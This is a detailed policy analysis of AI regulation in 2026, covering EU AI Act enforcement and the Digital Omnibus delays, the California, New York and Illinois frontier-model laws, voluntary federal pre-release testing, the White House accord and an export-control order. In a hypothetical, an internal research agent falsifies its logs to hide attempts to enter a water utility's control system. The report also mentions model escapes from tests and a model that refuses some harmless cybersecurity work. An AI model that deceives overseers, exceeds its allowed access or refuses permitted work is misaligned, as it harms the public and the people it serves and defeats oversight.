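Virkkunen explained in Lisbon that the companies had been sending incident reports, but officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The threat of punishment can stop a company from hiding incidents, but it doesn't help with incidents the company overlooks unless the company must also look for them and the AI Office checks that it does.

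As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had carried out an evaluation under the Act, ordered a developer to change or withdraw a model, or imposed a fine. Virkkunen said in November that officials were still analysing the replies to the August requests and that formal investigations were possible. The open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to use every step, up to fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and the Commission could still impose a fine. But developers do not yet know how it will treat a company that answers its requests and changes little.

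### The dates that moved

The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on the planned day, but another large part of the AI Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems, was delayed. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending, education and policing, or as safety parts in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable.

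| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties apply | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models: enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the EU adopted the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have applied.

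The argument for postponing was mainly practical, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and several governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. Without standards, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing of a diagnostic system, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a broader delay, a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

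People who apply for jobs or loans, however, must wait another sixteen months for protections the EU had already enacted. Some will wait much longer, because under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in early 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Under the original timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from launch.

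The delay was also unfair to companies that had prepared on time. They had paid for lawyers and testing, while competitors that gambled on a postponement saved that money. Companies that saw this happen may gamble that the next deadline will be postponed too.

The case for waiting for standards is strong, because a duty that nobody can interpret creates paperwork without making systems safer. The exemption for systems launched in the meantime is harder to defend, because legislators could have moved the date and still required those systems to comply eventually. They did at least choose fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of standards. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, although the dates that legislators replaced had also been fixed.

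The EU probably kept the timetable for general-purpose models because more of the preparation was complete. Companies had the code to follow, while the standards needed for other parts of the law were missing. A single office in Brussels was responsible for enforcement, rather than authorities in 27 countries. There were also few enough companies for officials to talk to most of them in advance. The escapes of July 2026 would have made a late postponement embarrassing, but by then the EU had already adopted the amending law without delaying the rules for these models.

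The same law also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on schedule, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Companies had less than five months' notice, and the Commission's guidelines were still in draft. However, a company can comply with a ban by not selling the product, which doesn't require a technical standard.

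## State laws in the United States with fixed dates for reports and audits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier models. New York and Illinois reused much of California's wording, but New York shortened the deadline for reporting an incident and created a register of developers, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit.

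### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most advanced. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

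A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise to explain changes, but under this law a developer can be fined for failing to do so. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

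Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
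| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | none | from 1 January 2027, renewed every two years | from 1 January 2027, renewed yearly |
| Independent audit | none | none | yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The original would have taken effect after 90 days, but the amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, moved the date to 1 January 2027. Some summaries still describe the original version, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which states that New York covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe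 as 100 casualties. The amended act has no cost threshold and, like California's law, sets the casualty figure at more than 50.

New York also gave its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the power to add reporting duties by regulation. For example, the office could require developers to submit more information after an incident.

### Registration and audits

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contacts. The company also pays a share of the regulator's costs.

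The broadcaster WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register in New York starting in November. The amended act contains no November date, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Both could be right if the state opened registration before the law took effect.

The law bars a developer that fails to register from operating in the state, but the specific penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Embarrassment may be a stronger incentive to file, because both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

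The audit is Illinois's main addition. Legislators in California and New York had dropped requirements for outside evaluators amid industry opposition, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, sets these terms:

- The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other.
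- The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that it read them on site and take no copies.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls.
- The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

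This audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so the auditor need not test the model. A developer with strict, precise rules might therefore fail where one with a vague framework could pass. The audit is still useful because it would reveal whether a company had skipped tests it promised to run. But the quality of the framework matters as much as the quality of the auditor, and most published frameworks have scored badly.

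### One incident, three states

Suppose that a company with $2 billion in revenue offers its models in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that an AI agent used for internal research has falsified its activity logs. The agent did so to hide its attempts to enter the control system of a water utility, and this was not part of a test. All three laws count deception of this kind as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company then has these deadlines:

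- **9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March.** If the agent's actions pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority. One call would probably satisfy all three laws.
- **9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.** The company must report to New York's new office and, in Illinois, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **Tuesday 16 March.** It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

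In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot safely wait until it has finished investigating. If the falsified logs were enough to support that belief on Monday, the company would miss the deadline by waiting for its investigators to confirm the cause on Friday.

The states require nearly the same information, so one short document can serve all of them. Once a company has written it for the earliest deadline, it gains little by waiting another twelve days to send it to California. The shortest deadline may therefore become the usual one, even in states that allow more time.

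However, the laws leave out many serious events. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might not have had to report some of the escapes that alarmed European officials in summer 2026.

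If the company hid the incident, it could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first offence, or $3 million in total. California and Illinois also protect employees who disclose violations, which makes concealment riskier. New York's amended act has no such protection.

These fines are less likely to make developers get an audit than file a short report, because an audit costs more. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and Illinois always imposes the maximum penalty. A developer that refuses the audit saves $1 million in the first year, then loses $1 million in each later year. If the state punishes only half of all refusals, the expected fine never exceeds $1.5 million, and refusing is cheaper every year. Illinois will therefore have to rely partly on developers' concern for their reputation or their willingness to be audited.

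### How a state rule can spread

A large state can influence what companies do elsewhere when they cannot afford to leave its market and running a separate version of their business there would be expensive. California's car emission standards are the classic example. Frontier AI developers fit this pattern well because they normally sell the same model across the country, and a framework they publish for Californians is available to everyone.

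Some duties don't spread this way. A developer can report an incident to California without telling Texas. It could also limit some safeguards to customers in one state, though a safeguard built into the model during training would be hard to confine. So published documents will probably reach other states almost automatically, but those states will probably receive confidential reports only if they pass similar laws.

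The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard", and *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes much the same view. These are reasonable predictions, but they are based on the laws' similar wording and developers' nationwide operations, not on evidence that any developer has changed its behaviour.

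The evidence that the rules have spread among legislators is better. New York's final law closely follows California's, writes Caitlin Andrews for the privacy association IAPP, and she quotes Governor Kathy Hochul calling the result a "unified benchmark". Illinois copied whole passages. A Utah bill used the same computing threshold and California's 15-day deadline.

It is hard to show that California's SB 53 caused developers to adopt the practices it requires, because twelve companies had already published safety frameworks by March 2025, six months before it became law. The law's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already doing so. Better evidence would be a company releasing information nationwide that it had withheld until a state required it.

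There is no public evidence on incident reporting yet. California's first summary, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, will contain only anonymous totals. Until then, the reports themselves can go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions, but not to the public (CalMatters, 2025). New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

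### Washington's pressure on the states

The federal government has put pressure on the states to regulate less. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws and set conditions for some funding from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. States with onerous laws would lose their non-deployment funds, the money left after construction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had the same 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state AI rules.

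An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and overriding, or preempting, one normally requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, money and an agency's interpretation of existing law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed.

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice.
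- **FTC statement.** On 1 July, almost four months after the deadline, the commission voted to seek comments on a draft. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and the statement was still only a proposal in late November.
- **Broadband money.** The outlet describes the funding condition but names no state that has lost money under it. Broadband is its main subject, so it would probably have mentioned a prominent case, but this does not prove that there was none.

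The lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's law. EPIC criticized the new law for dropping "many important safety and testing requirements," but that does not show why legislators dropped them. Legislators replaced the old law before a court ruled, so the case did not test the federal government's legal theory.

In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of Utah's state Senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but the letter helped stop it in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months after the letter, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

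Illinois enacted its law in July despite the administration's opposition. Federal pressure seems to work best on legislators who share the president's party, or on a state already reconsidering its law, though there are too few cases to be sure.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made a smaller proposal (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

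A safety group thought that draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft's three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the three state laws, and whether those laws would survive depends partly on what counts as "new". States could still protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

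The bill's prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both houses. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. They count 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a Democratic bill will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

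This uncertainty matters most for the Illinois audits, which developers have until 2028 to prepare for. Opponents could persuade Congress to abolish the requirement before then, so a company that expects them to succeed has a reason to put off hiring an auditor.

### One national rule or many

The trade group CCIA, which represents technology companies, makes the main business case for a national rule. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that companies face conflicting requirements and that small firms may leave states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

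CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its complaint is stronger against those laws as a whole than against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which use nearly identical definitions and place their main burdens on companies with over $500 million in revenue. All three also let the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, although Illinois would require that standard to include audits.

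A better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. One federal agency could compare incidents across companies and warn the whole country, while three states with separate confidential reports might each miss a pattern.

The states' main reply is that Congress has not acted. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. States can also test ideas before Congress adopts them. Kate Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Fiefia's objection to a temporary freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."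 The Illinois audit requirement supports his point, since it became law less than a year after California's weaker act.

The states have the better case if the alternative is a freeze on their laws with little federal regulation to replace them, but their case is weaker against a strong federal law. Floor preemption would let states exceed the federal minimum, but companies would still face different rules, and somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. If a federal law required audits and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state law with a 72-hour deadline and no audits would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress could avoid much of that dispute by comparing each duty separately.

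## Federal testing before release and the White House accord

The White House pressed states to regulate AI less while arranging for federal officials to examine some frontier models before release. It relied on testing agreements with a small government centre, an executive order of 2 June 2026, and an accord that six companies signed on 29 September. A developer can decline to take part in any of these without breaking the law.

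### The testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It grew out of the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Those agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and included joint research on how to evaluate them. In spring 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing before release.

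No law requires a developer to sign such an agreement or to act on what the testers find. No statute establishes the centre either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so a later secretary could presumably close it. The bill would write the centre into law and have it license outside organisations to audit developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation.

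### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a possible executive order, and an early draft would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

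The order he signed in June shortened the review period to 30 days. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text otherwise nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. Politico called the shorter period the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

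The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. **Threshold.** Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
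2. **Enquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. **Access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

In the third step, the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public a month later, the government could have access from 30 January, two months before the public.

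The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a much narrower scope than that of the European code or the state laws. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. CAISI doesn't appear in the order, though its parent department has a consulting role.

The order also disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can therefore review a model, but the order gives them no way to stop its release if they dislike what they find.

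Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). His complaint was fair, because on his first day back in office Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that placed mandatory duties on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

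### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The accord was still confidential in mid-September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reports that neither the companies nor the government must publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place. The main public evidence of participation comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

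It is also unclear which models the framework leaves out, beyond those below the cyber threshold. The biggest uncertainty is whether it covers open models, whose weights anyone can download. In the weeks before the deadline, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to a source cited in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. Both companies sell mainly closed models, so they had a commercial interest in having open models covered. The request also made sense for safety, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

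Several groups objected to the secrecy. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Five Democratic senators, including Warner, had already asked for an explanation in August, when they also objected to an export-control order that had made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, which no American official can suddenly withdraw.

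There is good reason to keep the benchmark itself classified, since attackers could use published test questions and developers could train a model to pass or fail them. But this doesn't justify hiding the rules on who is eligible, how long a review lasts, and who sees the results. The senators' request for a public reply, with a classified annex if necessary, is a sensible compromise.

### What a developer gains by joining

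The order offers developers some practical benefits. Officials may share the results of the classified benchmark, which could reveal weaknesses that the developer missed. The developer also learns whether its model is covered and helps choose the first outside users. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, which should ease developers' fear of leaks.

Government testers may also know things that a company doesn't. OpenAI made this argument in its June proposal for a federal law, citing the government's classified intelligence and its expertise in cyber defence and weapons. Khan (2026), who critiques the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replies that officials cannot yet easily use this knowledge to test models because they lack workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing.

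But in exchange, the order gives developers no protection from lawsuits, no preference in federal contracts, and no rights they could enforce in court. Secrecy also removes most of the reputational benefit, because customers cannot tell which developers took part.

The remaining incentive is goodwill, since a developer that cooperates may expect gentler treatment from an administration that has other ways to hurt it. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. If he is right, the scheme would carry a hidden penalty for staying out,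 despite being voluntary on paper, and some developers may join mainly to stay in favour.

The main drawback of joining is a delayed release. If each day of waiting cost a developer $1 million in sales, the maximum wait would cost $90 million under the May draft and $30 million under the signed order. The actual cost could be close to zero, because the company can run its own final tests during the government's review. This low cost may explain why a developer would join even though the benefits are so uncertain.

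### When a time limit binds the tester

Developers fear open-ended reviews because an official who never finishes can block a model without having to justify a refusal. A time limit removes that danger and also puts pressure on the tester. The amount of pressure depends on what happens if time runs out.

OpenAI's June proposal would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the review was late. Khan points out that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models limits how strong such a requirement can be.

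Suppose the law allows 30 days for a review, each review takes 25, and the centre has two teams. Three developers submit models on 1 March. The first two reviews finish on 26 March, when a team can start on the third model. That review would finish on 20 April, but the developer can release the model on 31 March, after five days of testing.

If the law instead banned release until the review was complete, the third developer would lose 20 days of sales because the government had hired too few people. Both problems become more likely when competition leads developers to release models at the same time. A developer could also exploit the first rule by submitting its model in a busy week or answering the testers' questions slowly. Starting the clock only when the testers have full access would prevent the slow answers, but many models could still arrive at once.

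More staff would help most, though governments struggle to keep them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that on several occasions British officials he worked with had left for OpenAI at short notice.

Other proposals would give the tester more power, or a different kind. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A bill analysed in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* would require access before release, but the NSA's director would then only share guidance, which the developer could choose whether to act on. A late review would matter less under that bill because the review couldn't stop a release even if it were finished on time.

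The question does not arise under the June order because participation is voluntary. The government can ask for up to 30 days, and a developer can leave early.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September several developers had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, and OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a new version of Astra because of its internal test results. Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* records that Microsoft's chief executive was also at the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign.

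The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
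- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that independently assesses the same thing.
- **A committee of independent directors** that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down.

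This structure resembles the one banks and listed companies use for financial controls. It has an advantage over a published safety framework because an auditor who reports to independent directors can bypass managers who would rather not hear bad news. For companies that already have safety teams, the outside auditor and the board committee are probably the main additions.

Enforcement is much weaker. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Illinois, by comparison, will require developers to publish a redacted report. The accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. None of the four layers requires a company to halt development at a stated level of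 risk, which even the Seoul signatories had promised to do.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. They can prosecute a crime after it happens, but that does not ensure that a developer tests its model beforehand.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" because every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies preparing for the largest share offerings in history would voluntarily regulate themselves rather than maximise their value. His worry is reasonable, but a share offering also gives a company some reason to behave well, since investors may punish it for a public failure.

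### The dates announced in December

The accord set no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced dates for several steps. CNA (2026) reports them in wording that varies from step to step.

| Date | Step | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
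| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

"Committed" is the strongest of these verbs, and "will aim to" is the weakest, because a company that tries to convene its committee by 31 January and fails has still done what it said it would. "Agreed" is closer to "committed", but it is CNA's own word, while the other two are from White House passages that CNA quotes, so the difference between "agreed" and "committed" may mean nothing.

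The weak verb for the board committee is harder to dismiss. In September the companies said they were "committed" to all four layers, including this one, but in December they only aimed to hold the first meeting by a certain date. Some boards may need to appoint new independent directors first, which could explain the change. But softer wording matters more here than elsewhere because this is the step at which directors would examine whether the company had kept its promises.

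The steps are also modest. The auditor a company hires by 31 December need not have examined anything by then, and none of the announced dates is for a first audit report. A company can also announce a process for controls before the controls exist. The minimum standards are internal, and CNA's report gives no common definition of what they must contain.

The announcement of the process will be the easiest step for outsiders to check, because it has to be public. For the other steps, they may depend on what the companies or the White House choose to disclose. The dates still improve on the September text, which would have let a company postpone everything indefinitely without missing a deadline.

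### The threat of law behind the accord

The accord includes a mild threat, or perhaps a forecast, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." On the day of the signing, Warner tried to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

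Warner's bill would require developers to hand over a model at least 45 days before launch, while the June order lets them voluntarily offer up to 30 days of access.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges" and an answer to the patchwork of state laws. His objection alone was enough to block the request, so the episode doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

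Cruz was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A Senate draft reported in mid-September would have imposed a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But by the morning of the White House lunch, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz said any committee work would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation.

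The companies therefore signed when a federal law looked unlikely in the short run, but they may have been thinking further ahead. Three days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress.

Democrats won control in November's elections, which made a law more likely because from January they can choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Some Republicans would help them. Josh Hawley wants to require testing before release and hold companies liable for recklessly designed agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him rejecting any role for companies in writing the rules.

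But the Democrats will be four Senate seats short of the number normally needed to end debate. Trump could also veto any bill that passes, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI.

The other source of pressure is the task force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Crowell & Moring writes that the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if it is counted from the announcement, one day after the last date in the accord. The report could record which companies had kept to the timetable, although the task force's announced remit does not require it.

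The December dates came a month after the elections, and companies that expect a hostile Congress have a reason to show progress. A simpler explanation that also fits the timing is that a task force formed in October needed two months to organise a meeting.

The threat of legislation explains some signatures better than others. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for mandatory federal testing, so a statute would give them something they say they want, though perhaps in a form they would dislike. The threat probably mattered more to Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had played down fears of runaway AI.

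Honouring the accord protects a company from a new law only if it makes Congress less likely to act. With six signatories, each company's conduct is easy to see, and one embarrassing failure could give legislators an argument for a law. The Seoul commitments had twenty signatories and little prospect of a law if they failed. Because the protection depends on how Congress reacts, companies that fear a statute have an incentive to take steps outsiders can see, such as announcing a process or naming an auditor, and much less reason to pay for a demanding audit that nobody else will read.

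## The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any power to license new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed permission before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and the company took both offline for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this requirement was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

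The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the general public and set it to refuse most cybersecurity work, including some harmless requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

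### From release to restoration

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published when the controls ended.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released both models.
- **11 June.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a Politico report relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.
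- **12 June.** A private letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
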